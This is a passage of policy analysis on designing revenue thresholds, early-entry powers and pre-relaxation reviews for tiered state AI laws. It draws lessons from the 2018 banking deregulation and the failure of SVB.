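The state AI laws could measure revenue over the latest four quarters instead of the last calendar year, and give a developer 90 days to comply after it passes $500 million. If its revenue is growing ninefold a year, the figure rises by about 73 percent each quarter. In the worst case, the developer crosses the line just after one quarterly check, waits for the next and then uses its 90 days. Its yearly revenue would be about $1.5 billion when the duties begin:

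$500 million × 9^(1/4) × 9^(1/4) = $1.5 billion

Under the present rule it can reach $4.5 billion. The drawback for a developer is that it has to start complying in a hurry, perhaps because of one large contract that it later loses. It could also meet the deadline with a safety framework that staff ignore. A rule could therefore require the published framework and incident plans first, and the full audit later, after the developer has had time to follow its own procedures.

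Officials could also have the power to move a developer into a stricter tier before it reaches the size threshold. The Federal Reserve had such a power over SVB under the 2018 law, yet the bank was in Category IV when it failed. The power would therefore have helped only if something had forced officials to consider using it.

One solution is to require officials to decide in writing, within 60 days, whether a developer should stay in the lower tier whenever its revenue triples in a year or its model performs worryingly in a test. They could still leave the developer there, but they would have to give reasons. Batista makes a similar proposal for banks on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, arguing that decisions that prolong a delay should require stronger justification and be reviewed when they are made.

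Early entry would burden some small developers more than the other designs would, because they could not be sure which duties they would face next year, and investors dislike that uncertainty. Officials might also use the power against a company that had fallen out of political favor. To guard against this, Mehta proposes letting courts review such decisions. The law could also limit the grounds for early entry to capability, security and growth.

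### A review before duties are relaxed

A legislature could require an independent review before it or an agency raises a threshold or removes a duty. For each firm about to leave the upper tier, the reviewers would assess what harm the firm could cause, how quickly it could change, and who would still monitor it.

Congress passed the 2018 law despite the Congressional Budget Office's warning about bank failures. A better review in 2019 might have covered the case of a bank growing into the $100–250 billion tier with concentrated, uninsured deposits. That could have persuaded the Federal Reserve to keep the old foreign exposure test or add a measure of uninsured funding. But the board adopted the new rules over Brainard's dissent, so a review without some power to delay the change would probably have had little effect.

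The drawback for small developers is that outdated duties last longer. This could matter a great deal in AI, where cheaper computation may push many harmless companies over a threshold within a few years. A six-month deadline would limit the delay. The review could also become a formality if the officials who want the change choose the reviewer, as the argument over Starling illustrates.

Mehta proposes sunset clauses, which end a regime unless legislators renew it, to stop officials from abusing powers they have inherited. But these clauses would undermine a required review, because the regime's duties would end if the legislature did nothing. A better compromise would let the powers to collect information and move firms between tiers expire on a fixed date, but keep incident reporting, which records what has gone wrong, until a review finds that it is no longer needed.
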